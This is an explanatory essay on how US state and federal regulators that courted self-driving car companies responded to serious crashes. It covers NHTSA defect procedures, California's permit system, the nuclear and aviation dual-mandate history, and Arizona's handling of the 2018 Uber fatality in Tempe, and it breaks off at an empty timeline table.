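# How governments that courted self-driving companies responded to serious incidents

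## Who regulates self-driving cars in the United States, and why states wanted the companies

Self-driving cars use sensors and software to do work a human driver would otherwise do. Companies have tested them on American public roads since the early 2010s, and some now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Federal agencies oversee vehicle safety, states decide who may operate them on their roads, and the cities where the cars drive have little power over them.

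Several of these governments also wanted the industry. Arizona kept its rules light, and the federal Department of Transportation now promotes automated vehicles as a matter of national leadership. A government that tries to attract or keep companies it also regulates is a host government, and it is in an awkward position when one of their vehicles hurts someone. If it responds slowly or mildly, that may be because it wants the company to stay, or because it has few legal tools, or too few staff and poor information. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of the legal tools.

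### Driver assistance and automated driving

Investigating a crash starts with establishing whether the human or the system was supposed to be driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2 the human drives, even when a Level 2 system such as Tesla's Autopilot is steering and controlling speed. PAVE (2026), a public education campaign, says in its handout that people using Level 0 to 2 features are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". At Levels 3 to 5 the system drives. A person must take over on request at Level 3, but nobody has to at Level 4 as long as the car stays within set areas or conditions. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere.

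Level 2 is driver assistance, while Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS). Product names such as Autopilot, ProPilot and Pilot Assist add to public confusion about what the cars can do, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a fatal crash in Arizona.

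Prototypes are also hard to classify. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but its unfinished system relied on a human operator to step in during an emergency. The operator therefore had to watch the road, just as a Tesla owner using Autopilot does.

The distinction also determines which government matters most. A customer can buy a car with driver assistance and use it in any state, so the main check on the product is federal defect law. Some states require a company to get permission before running an ADS on public roads.

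### Who can do what

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls. It does not approve models before sale; manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Its standards cover matters such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, but none sets a minimum for how well an ADS drives. The NTSB found, for instance, that Uber broke no federal standard when it switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking during its tests, because no standard required the feature. According to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm's summary of the federal strategy of September 2026, NHTSA was then still preparing an advance notice, the call for comments that comes before a proposed rule, on minimum performance standards for ADS.

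States license drivers, register vehicles, and write and enforce traffic law. The 2026 strategy leaves that division of responsibility unchanged. AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework* reports state highway officials' view that vehicle safety is a federal obligation, while states and localities should remain the "primary authorities" on the rules of the road. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would override state and local bans on automated passenger vehicles, but a House committee left it out of the large transportation package it passed in the spring, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

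The old division of authority assumes that the driver and the car are separate. With a test vehicle, it may be unclear whether the computer or the operator is in control, and the NTSB argued in 2019 that this left gaps in both state and federal oversight. States without a testing policy exposed the public to unsafe practices, and NHTSA's thin guidance gave states no good way to judge a company's safety plan. State and federal regulators can also help each other. As Fischer points out, a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may be evidence of a defect that NHTSA can pursue.

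The NTSB investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations, but it cannot compel anyone to act. Sumwalt (2019), then the board's chairman, told the Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that the NTSB "is not a regulatory agency". He gave the example of a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, involving a Tesla on Autopilot. The board afterward asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying that manufacturers confine Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so and would use its authority if it saw a defect trend. The board could only record the response as unacceptable, and Sumwalt called NHTSA's reactive approach misguided in his testimony.

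In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated vehicle may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry and charge passengers. San Francisco controls neither decision. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject an application by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to run commercially throughout the city. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that the authority's letter described 911 calls about automated vehicles that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours. In August 2023 the CPUC approved round-the-clock commercial service for Cruise, the robotaxi company of General Motors. When a blackout stranded Waymo cars across the city in December 2025, Mayor Daniel Lurie personally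 contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company remove them. California police officers have since gained the power to issue a notice when a driverless car commits a traffic violation, but the notice carries no set penalty.

### A federal defect case, step by step

Most defect cases begin with complaints from drivers. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 of them and judged that 32,482 needed a closer look, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). The agency also reviews death and injury claims that manufacturers must file, and since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Staff score each possible defect on how badly it could hurt someone, whether a driver would notice the fault in time, and how often it happens. A high score can lead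 to a formal investigation.

A defect investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation. Investigators send the manufacturer a letter asking for technical documents and records of complaints and claims, then judge whether the evidence points to an unreasonable safety risk. If they need more, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, where they can run tests at NHTSA's research center and ask rival manufacturers for comparable data. If the evidence holds up and the company still hasn't acted, a panel of agency experts can review the file before NHTSA sends a letter requesting a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can make a formal finding and order the recall, and the Justice Department can go to court to enforce it.

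Cases seldom get that far. Manufacturers usually file a recall while the investigation is still open, and often before one begins, which is why there were 966 recalls in 2019 but only 88 formal investigations. A manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known about it, notify owners within 60 days and fix the problem for free. A software fault may be fixed with an update. If the fix looks inadequate, NHTSA can open a recall query, a new investigation of whether the fix works.

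The system's weakness is that it is slow. The Transportation Department's inspector general sampled 27 NHTSA investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed their time targets (*NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety*, 2023). NHTSA has since adopted longer targets, which it publishes in *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

| Stage | Target at the time of the audit | Average time open in the 2018–2019 sample | Target now |
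|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 days | 8 months |
| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 days | 18 months |
| Recall query | 120 days | 488 days | 8 months |

The averages understate how long investigations take, since 11 of the 27 cases were still open when the auditors counted. Preliminary evaluations in a smaller sample from 2021 had a shorter average of 296 days, but half of those cases were also unfinished. Lack of staff explains only part of the delays. The relevant divisions of the defects office grew from 54 to 88 people between 2016 and 2021, but the office kept opening about the same number of investigations each year. Staff told the auditors that a large volume of correspondence, slow internal approvals and manufacturers' requests for more time had delayed them. They also said they gave priority to cooperative working relationships with manufacturers.

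That last reason sounds like deference to industry, but the audit covered defects of every kind, from airbags to fuel leaks, so the delays affected ordinary carmakers too. Showing that NHTSA was more lenient with automated driving would require evidence that it was even slower in those cases. Opening an investigation also does not take cars off the road, so any hazard usually continues until the company acts.

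### A state permit case, step by step

A state that issues permits can immediately stop the cars from operating. California has the most extensive permit system. To test with a person in the driving seat, a company applies to the DMV, whose staff review the application and can ask for more information. The company must have trained its operators and already tested in controlled conditions, and it must report crashes and charge no fares. Testing with nobody inside requires a separate permit with stricter terms, including continuous remote monitoring. Offering the vehicles for public use requires a deployment permit.

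Nearly all the early permits were for testing with an operator. As of January 2019, the DMV had approved 62 of these, one for testing without an operator and none for deployment. By June 2026, according to the California Assembly, 36 companies held a permit to test with an operator, six had received one for driverless testing, and three had received permission to deploy without a human driver.

Until recently, the DMV could sanction a company already on the road only by suspending or revoking its permit. When Cruise vehicles kept blocking streets in the summer of 2023, officials negotiated a voluntary agreement to halve the fleet because they had no power to order the cut. Under rules that took effect in April 2026, they can impose targeted restrictions, such as limits on fleet size, area or hours, or require a person in the vehicle.

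In October 2021 a test vehicle from Pony.ai, a smaller company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly suspended the company's permit. NHTSA investigated and traced the crash to a software check that could mistake a tiny rounding error for a fault in the car's location. The system had shut itself off, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled the three affected vehicles. By late 2022 the DMV had let the company drive again on condition that it kept a safety driver aboard. The DMV then suspended the permit a second time, over violations involving test drivers, and restored it at the end of the year. Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California.

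The return conditions in that case were specific to the company. The 2026 rules set a general procedure for lifting restrictions, in which a company applies to the DMV with data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies. As of June 2026, the DMV had taken action against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, according to the Assembly's count.

### How state rules differed in 2019

Few states had anything like this when testing spread. Using data from the National Conference of State Legislatures, the NTSB found that in June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing automated vehicles and 29 did. Arizona was counted among the 29, even though it required nothing of companies testing with a person aboard beyond what applied to ordinary traffic.

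Pennsylvania fell between the two. It had no testing guidance when Uber was running cars in Pittsburgh before the Tempe crash, and published guidance about four months after it. Applying was voluntary, but companies that applied had to describe how they would train operators and keep them attentive. Above 25 mph, they needed either a second person in the front or enhanced training for a single operator. All six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each for more information before granting a permit.

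The federal government also relied on voluntary reporting. NHTSA invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment covering twelve areas, such as cybersecurity and crash data, but did not require or evaluate these assessments. By November 2019, 16 companies had submitted one. Since 62 developers held California testing permits, at least 46 companies with permission to test on public roads there had not.

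Stricter rules were not necessarily better. The NTSB noted that nobody had studied how well the state systems worked. It also cited criticism of California's requirement to report every disengagement, meaning each time the automation shut off or a human took over. A developer could improve its numbers by leaving the system on longer in situations it handled badly. California dropped the requirement in 2026 and now asks for other data, such as how often vehicles get stuck in traffic lanes.

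### What states hoped to gain

As with any new industry, states wanted jobs, resident engineers, investment in offices and test sites, and a reputation as the place where the technology was developed. These hopes are easier to document than the returns. Seven months after the Tempe death, Arizona's governor created an institute for automated mobility, led by people from the state's commerce, transportation and academic bodies. The institute was to promote the industry by helping the technology advance, and to help police it by working on policy recommendations for how the vehicles should operate.

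Federal officials have presented self-driving cars as a matter of national competition. Announcing a federal framework in April 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that "we're in a race with China to out-innovate", as quoted in Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* announced a strategy in September 2026 that lists safety first among its goals. The strategy promises the first standards for automated driving competence, along with cuts in red tape and expanded commercial operation. The department both promotes the industry and regulates its safety. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox, a robotaxi maker, from standards that its unconventional vehicles do not meet, allowing 2,500 of them on the road for two years under closer oversight. The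 same summer, NHTSA wrote to the industry demanding better behavior around emergency responders.

The industry settled in a few states. Of the crashes companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021, 1,352 were in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, with fewer than 100 in any other state. These counts reflect where the cars operate. By September 2025, Waymo alone was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California.

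There is little evidence that strict rules drove companies to other states, though a state eager for the business might fear it, since 21 states required nothing in 2019. California had one of the most demanding systems in the country and 62 permit holders, but this is weak evidence because Silicon Valley's engineers were already there, an advantage Arizona lacked. Pennsylvania is a better test. Its officials told the NTSB that companies sought the voluntary permit because it served as the state's stamp of approval, so there, at least, some regulation was part of the state's appeal. In Washington, D.C., which still requires a driver in the vehicle, Councilmember Charles Allen introduced a permit bill in 2026. He said he did not want the city to fall behind, but he saw an advantage in going second.

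## Four explanations of how a welcoming government responds to a crash

When a self-driving car hurts someone, officials in the state that invited the company have to decide whether to stop it, for how long, and what to ask of its competitors. People disagree about whether a slow decision has more to do with wanting to keep the company or with lacking enough powers, staff and information. The state may also have reason to be strict, because the public tends to blame a whole industry for one company's crash. Some people argue that strictness leads to more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. More than one of these can be true of the same case.

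### Courting companies weakens enforcement

One explanation is regulatory competition. Companies can move, so a developer can compare states, settle where the rules suit it, and then press other states to follow. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues write in *The Future of AI Is in the States* (2023) that differences between states give firms leverage to extract favorable policies from governments competing for their business. They add that state legislators often point to a neighboring state when pushing a bill, for fear of losing people and companies to it. If each state undercuts the next, the result is a race to the bottom, though Mallinson and colleagues say competition can also lead to a race to the top.

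According to The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2021), states with self-driving laws tend to accommodate developers because lawmakers believe they are competing for growth. Pittsburgh asked testing companies for a yearly report of the more serious crashes and the number of jobs the testing supported, and used the reports to publicize the jobs. The article warns that too much accommodation "can sometimes end in disaster".

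Capture is slower and harder to see. Regulators depend on companies for technical knowledge and data, and over time may come to view problems as the companies do. The federal defect investigators who said they prioritized cooperative relationships with manufacturers may be an example.

The best-documented cases involve a dual mandate, where one agency has a legal duty both to promote an industry and to police its safety. Two American agencies had such a mandate, and Congress changed both.

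**The Atomic Energy Commission.** In 1954 Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the weapons program, to encourage commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker 2000) calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Much of the urgency to develop nuclear power came from fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. One commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race", much as the transportation secretary now speaks of a race with China. Another, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could end the technology before it got started.

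In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much more complex design than usual, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC granted the construction permit even though its panel of outside safety experts had found too little information to be sure that the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

By 1971, engineers had realized that the containment building around a large reactor might not hold if the core melted, so safety depended on emergency systems that would flood the core with water. In small-scale tests that year, about 90 percent of that water escaped through the same break that had drained the reactor. The simulated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result was hardly conclusive. But it came at a very awkward time, because utilities wanted faster licensing and the chairman of the Atomic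 Energy Commission was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor program.

The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It also decided to publish interim cooling rules before its task force had finished studying the problem, though the rules would require some plants to run at lower power. But news of the tests got out, and Walker concludes that the AEC's haste lent credibility to critics who thought it was too intent on promoting nuclear power to pay attention to safety.

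The AEC had kept its promotional and regulatory staff separate since 1961, but this did not satisfy its critics. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its development work to a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Both opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). According to the NRC's *Our History*, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the two duties in different agencies.

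The NRC (2014) has credited the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but that is the agency's account of its own founding. In 1979, four years after the NRC opened, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the agency had to rethink operator training and emergency planning. Separating regulation from promotion had not given the regulator the knowledge it lacked.

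A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to regulate air travel for safety and also to promote its development. In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades. Lunken recalls in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that critics accused the agency of letting cost-cutting affect safety. In June, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to give the FAA one primary mission, "safety and only safety". In the final debate on the bill in October, Senator Olympia Snowe said it would remove the agency's "dual and dueling missions", according to the Congressional Record (1996).

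The change in the law was smaller than that. Under the heading "Elimination of dual mandate", Congress made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce. It struck out the word "promoting" but left "encouraging", and it added new aviation technology to the things the FAA should encourage. In the report that accompanied the bill, the negotiators for Congress wrote that they wanted to address "public perceptions" that promotion might conflict with safety, and that they did not intend to change the FAA's organization or functions. A crash made the dual mandate politically untenable, but Congress did not find that the mandate had weakened the FAA's oversight.

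If courting weakens enforcement, a government that courted a company should be slow to act after a serious crash. It would let the company pause voluntarily instead of ordering it to stop, leave the rules for other companies unchanged, and let the company resume on easy terms. The evidence would be stronger if the same officials acted faster against a company they had no wish to keep. It would count against this explanation if a government that had campaigned for a company quickly imposed its heaviest sanction, or was just as slow to act against companies it had never courted.

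### What studies of state competition have found

Researchers have tested only part of this argument. The closest study, *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy in the American States* (2024), combines interviews with a statistical analysis of pairs of states, which can test whether one state's policy follows another's and whether rivalry or learning better explains the link. It found substantial evidence that states learn from each other, helped by intergovernmental organizations and the private sector.

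That counts against the simple explanation that states pass laws mainly to undercut their neighbors. It doesn't rule out industry influence, since a state that learns about self-driving rules from self-driving companies may end up with roughly the same rules that competition would have produced. The study is also about adopting laws, and a state can enforce a strict law leniently.

Mallinson and colleagues offer an argument and a research agenda, but they don't newly estimate how far states loosen their rules. The research they review is mixed even on what companies want. Differing rules raise the cost of operating in several places, and making rules more uniform increases the number of entrepreneurs. But regional differences also give companies more room to experiment, which may attract investors.

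*Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018) argued that Britain took a "laid-back approach" to the risks of public testing because the government planned to build a national "cluster of excellence" that would attract foreign investment and skilled jobs. Britain's code of practice for testing had no legal force. The review relies on the government's own strategy papers, which are good evidence of the motive but weaker evidence that it shaped policy.

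It is not even clear whether the laws work. *State Laws for Autonomous Vehicle Safety, Equity, and Insurance* identified 30 states with relevant legislation, most with only one or two laws, and concluded that researchers lacked the data to judge their effectiveness.

The evidence is thin, and none of these studies measured how enforcement changes after an incident. Scholars have tested for races to the bottom in older fields such as pollution control, where they can count inspections and fines each year. There are too few serious self-driving incidents to do the same. The closest thing to an experiment would be one company's cars showing the same fault in several states at once, which is roughly what happened with Waymo in 2026.

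### Powers, staff and information set the pace

A regulator can also be slow because it lacks the legal power to take the necessary action, the staff to investigate, or the facts, rather than because it wants to please the company.

States differ a great deal in their powers over self-driving companies. Ahsan (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, found three models. In the lightest, a company only has to comply with existing law, so officials have no permit to suspend after a crash. In the next, the company certifies itself and officials monitor it. In the strictest, an agency must review and authorize the vehicles before deployment. Even California, which required permits, had no way to order Cruise to shrink its fleet in the summer of 2023.

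Getting useful information is the harder problem. According to The Regulatory Review, the collision and disengagement reports that companies filed in California contained almost no safety information beyond facts such as how many vehicles were involved and whether the automated one was moving. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* quotes Ensar Becic, an NTSB project manager, asking an industry symposium how anyone could judge a company's handling of risk when there were "no standards and assessment protocols".

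Regulators also could not wait for the cars to prove their safety on the road, because fatal crashes are rare per mile. The Manhattan Institute's *Why We Need Self-Driving Technology and How We Can Get It Faster* gives an average of 36,791 deaths a year in American motor-vehicle collisions from 2015 to 2019. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles a year in that period, so there were roughly 1.15 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has killed nobody, the highest death rate consistent with its record, at 95 percent confidence, is about three divided by the miles it has driven. It would therefore need around 260 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than average. The Regulatory Review cites an estimate by RAND, a research organization, that this kind of proof would take more than 500 years at the testing rates of the time.

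In the early years, a regulator had to judge safety largely from the company's own engineering records, and companies had little reason to hand them over. Interviewees in *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) consistently named the lack of incentives as a major obstacle to sharing data. The study proposes separating knowledge essential to safety, which companies should share, from design details, which they could keep private.

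If this explanation is right, the speed of a response should depend on the tools and facts that officials had at the time. Two governments with the same powers should move at about the same pace, even if their attitudes toward the industry differ. Officials who ran into a limit should also ask for more power or staff afterward. A regulator that had both the authority and the facts and still waited would be evidence against this explanation.

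However, governments partly choose the limits on their own power. In the 1960s, critics wanted the AEC to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers and lakes. The AEC replied that the law covered only radiation, and the Justice Department and federal courts agreed. But when members of Congress introduced bills to give it the power, the AEC opposed them unless fossil-fuel plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that nuclear power would be at a competitive disadvantage.

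The AEC also ran short of data on emergency cooling after it moved money from safety research on existing reactors to the breeder reactor, over the objections of its own regulatory staff. In both cases the agency really was constrained, and its promotional aims help explain why. Similarly, a state that wrote minimal rules to attract companies may later be unable to respond to a crash, and its officials can truthfully say so.

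### One company's crash damages them all

After the NTSB met in November 2019 about the Uber crash, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the public would ultimately accept or reject automated driving, and that "anybody's crash is everybody's crash", as Claims Journal reported. The board wanted developers to submit safety assessments and to stay off public roads until regulators had approved them. On Sumwalt's view, a government that wants the industry to succeed has a reason to be strict with a careless company, because that company's mistakes will also hurt careful ones.

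*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes a similar argument for oversight in general, Koopman's view that stronger regulation would build the public trust that deployment depends on. Under Koopman's fairly modest proposal, companies would certify that they follow the industry's own safety engineering standards, and regulators would set standards for reporting accidents.

California's regulators now also present safety rules as support for the industry. When the state adopted its 2026 rules, DMV director Steve Gordon said that they "support the growth of the AV industry by enhancing public safety and transparency" (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must complete 50,000 miles at each testing phase for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks, and must set out a structured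 argument that the vehicles are safe. The same rules allowed driverless trucks, which California had previously banned. Because the state tightened oversight and enlarged the market in one package, it is hard to tell which change was a concession made to get the other.

Nuclear history only partly supports this view. AEC officials knew that an accident could destroy the young industry or set it back for years, which gave them a reason to take safety seriously. But bad news could also damage confidence, so they had a reason to keep the cooling tests quiet. By the time they acted firmly, fewer people believed them. In June 1971 the AEC proposed cutting the radiation that plants were allowed to release by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public. Industry representatives protested, and many critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the new limits.

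A host acting to protect trust can therefore be expected to respond quickly and publicly after a crash, even where the law does not require it to. It would explain what went wrong and make the company show the public that it has fixed the problem. Other companies might welcome the action, or at least stay silent. Private negotiations and undisclosed findings would count against this explanation. Evidence that the crash did not change the public's view of other companies would also count against it, because the host would have had little need to protect trust.

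### Restrictions can cost lives

Some people think overreaction is the larger danger. The Manhattan Institute writes that "human drivers fail with disturbing frequency" and argues that Level 4 vehicles could greatly improve road safety. It also argues that regulators can monitor a company's fleet more effectively than privately owned cars, so its position is compatible with close supervision. The Heritage Foundation's *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles* calls for rules that protect safety while making investment and competition easier, and warns that China is moving faster. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* sets out Koopman's case for more oversight, but also reports the argument that overly cautious rules, especially during testing, could undermine the innovation that the benefits depend on.

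The harm done by suspending a self-driving fleet depends on how people travel instead. Suppose a regulator halts a fleet that would have driven 10 million miles without killing anyone, and human drivers cover all those miles. At 1.15 deaths per 100 million miles, the suspension would lead to about 0.12 deaths. Injuries would add to the harm, but the direct effect of stopping a small fleet for a few months is small. The safety argument against restrictions is much stronger if they delay the technology's spread across the country by years, or if the fleet is already large. It also depends on the cars being safer than human drivers, which nobody could establish in 2018. By 2026, Waymo had driven enough miles for a serious comparison.

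A government that takes this view should compare the cars with human drivers before it acts, choose a targeted restriction over a full suspension, and lift it once the company has fixed the fault. This can look like going easy on a favored company, but officials who oppose a restriction because the cars save lives should also want complete crash data and be willing to stop a company whose record is poor. The case for leniency fails if the restricted cars were no safer than human drivers, or if passengers would otherwise have taken the train. It also fails if a mild response leads to a second crash and a backlash that keeps the technology off the road longer than a restriction would have.

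### Four measures for comparing the cases

The same four measures apply to each of the cases that follow.

Time to a restriction is measured from the incident to the first binding limit on the company's operation, such as a suspension or a targeted restriction. In a federal defect case the equivalent is a recall, and it is useful to measure from both the first known crash and the opening of the investigation. The date of any company pause also matters, because a slow order is much more worrying if the cars were still running. A regulator has less reason to hurry when the company has already taken its cars off the road, as Uber did after the Tempe death.

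**Whether the regulator had the full facts.** When officials made their decision, they may not have known everything the company knew. If they acted late because a company withheld video or data, they were badly informed. If they had the evidence and did not act on it, as the AEC did with its cooling tests, courting becomes a more plausible explanation. Sometimes nobody, including the company, understands the fault yet.

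After a crash, a government can suspend one company or pass a regulation that binds them all. Voluntary guidance falls somewhere between the two. A narrow response may be right if the fault was peculiar to one company's software, so it matters whether competitors shared the weakness. Uber's test car had a single operator, for example, while some other companies put a second person in the vehicle. Delay also matters, because if a new rule takes years to arrive, other companies' cars keep running under the old ones until then.

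**Return conditions** are what the company must show before it can resume, who checks it, and whether the public can see the evidence. A fixed waiting period proves little by itself. An independent test of the repair is better evidence than the company's promise that it has made one. Where the company resumes also matters, because another government may set the conditions there. Uber, for example, resumed testing in Pittsburgh in late 2018.

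## Arizona after the Uber death: one company suspended, the rules unchanged

Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona had campaigned for Uber, but he suspended its self-driving tests eight days after one of its cars killed a woman in Tempe. That quick, heavy sanction counts against the idea that governments are slow to act against companies they have courted. However, Uber had taken its cars off the road a week before the suspension, and Arizona asked nothing new of the other companies testing there. Arizona's rules, which did not change after the crash, are better evidence of how firmly it regulated than the suspension is.

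### How Arizona won Uber

Ducey took office in early 2015 and soon ordered a state agency to stop citing Uber drivers under the taxicab laws. He then pushed through a law legalizing ride-hailing services, which his predecessor had vetoed the year before, according to CBS News' *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship with Arizona governor*.

On August 25, 2015, Governor Doug Ducey signed Executive Order 2015-09, directing state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars on public roads. The NTSB found only one requirement in it about automated driving, that someone inside or outside the car should direct its movement if necessary. Companies did not have to apply for permission or report on their tests. However, according to the Department of Energy's summary of the order, *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT)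 could add rules "necessary to support" the vehicles.

Ducey also created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee to advise ADOT. ADOT's announcement of the members, *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee*, tied the committee to the governor's aims of economic growth and new jobs. The committee first met on August 15, 2016, almost a year after the order, with nine of its ten members present, according to the minutes (Arizona Department of Transportation, 2016). One member, Kevin Biesty, said the committee's job was to see what impediments remained, not to throw up roadblocks, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

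That meeting lasted 42 minutes, including a slide presentation and public comment, according to ABC15's *Governor's Office* (2018). The committee met again in October 2016, but nobody took minutes, and it did not meet again before the crash. A representative later told NTSB investigators that the committee had decided many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety", and that it saw no need to do more as long as companies followed the executive order and existing law. This account comes from IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, which adds that neither the committee nor the state's transportation and public safety departments had collected any information from companies to monitor test safety.

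After the crash, the governor's office told ABC15 that the committee had served its purpose. It had held one meeting to review the executive order and another to review federal guidelines. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, was less sure what that purpose had been. He pointed out that California's legislature had specifically told its DMV to write regulations.

Arizona's light rules helped it attract Uber from California. In December 2016 Uber shut down its self-driving program in San Francisco after a dispute with state regulators. The next day it put its modified Volvos on trucks bound for Arizona (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*). That same day, the Arizona Department of Transportation said in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that the state was ideal for testing partly because there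 were "no special permits or licensing required". Officials hoped this approach would bring even more companies.

Ducey welcomed the cars at the Capitol and told reporters that California might not want Uber but Arizona did, according to the Phoenix television station 12 News. He said much the same in April 2017, when he took the first passenger ride in one of the cars. A witness for Arizona told the Senate of Canada that the first principle of the state's approach was "getting rid of burdensome regulations".

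Arizona had advertised to companies that it didn't require permits, so adding a permit requirement after a crash would have meant withdrawing part of its offer.

### What the emails showed

Ten days after the crash, *The Guardian* reported on emails between Ducey's staff and Uber executives, which the governor's office had released. The staff had set up meetings for Uber and directed its executives to Phoenix city officials when the company wanted a ban at the airport lifted. The governor's office also tweeted a message that Uber had suggested about its food delivery service. Uber invited a senior aide to work from its offices while in San Francisco, but the aide did not take up the offer.

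The email that drew the most attention was sent in August 2016, four days after the oversight committee first met. In it, an Uber executive told Ducey's deputy chief of staff that the company would start testing "some self-driving functionality" that weekend, with safety drivers at the wheel. The executive asked for the name of someone "discreet" in the Phoenix police whom Uber could tell in advance. According to 12 News, *The Guardian* took the email as evidence that Ducey and Uber had worked together to test the cars in secret.

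Ducey's spokesman, Patrick Ptak, called the allegation "100 percent false". In a reply printed in ABC15's *Emails detail close relationship between Governor Ducey and Uber*, the governor's office said he had signed the order allowing self-driving tests a year before the email. It also cited a newspaper article, published four days before the email, which reported that companies were already testing self-driving cars on Arizona roads.

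The governor's office had a good case on that narrow point. 12 News, which had obtained the emails through its own records request, agreed that it was hard to call self-driving cars a secret in Arizona by then. But the station pointed out that the public could not find out how the cars were performing, because the state required no reports on test drives or safety.

The emails are good evidence of a close relationship but weaker evidence about enforcement. The exchanges that reporters described were about access and publicity, and Arizona had so few rules for self-driving cars that Uber hardly needed the state to apply them leniently.

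### The crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, as an Uber test vehicle approached at 45 mph under automated control. According to the NTSB, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing into the car's path.

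The system recognized that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it within the braking limits that Uber's engineers had set. They had designed it not to brake hard if that would only soften a collision, and to rely on the human operator instead. The operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone, looked back at the road about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the automatic braking that Uber had switched off. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

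The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but traced it to how Uber ran the tests. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Supervisors still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

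The operator in the Tempe crash had completed the same route 73 times with the automation driving. People tend to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works, a problem known as automation complacency that can occur in any company's test car. As of November 2019, prosecutors were still considering criminal charges against the operator, according to IEEE Spectrum. The NTSB also found that ADOT's insufficient oversight of testing contributed to the crash.

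State officials had never asked Uber for its safety record, so they had no warning from it. IEEE Spectrum reports that Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but one car hit a bollard in a bicycle lane, and another struck a parked car after its operator took over to avoid a head-on collision.

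### The eight days, and what followed

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
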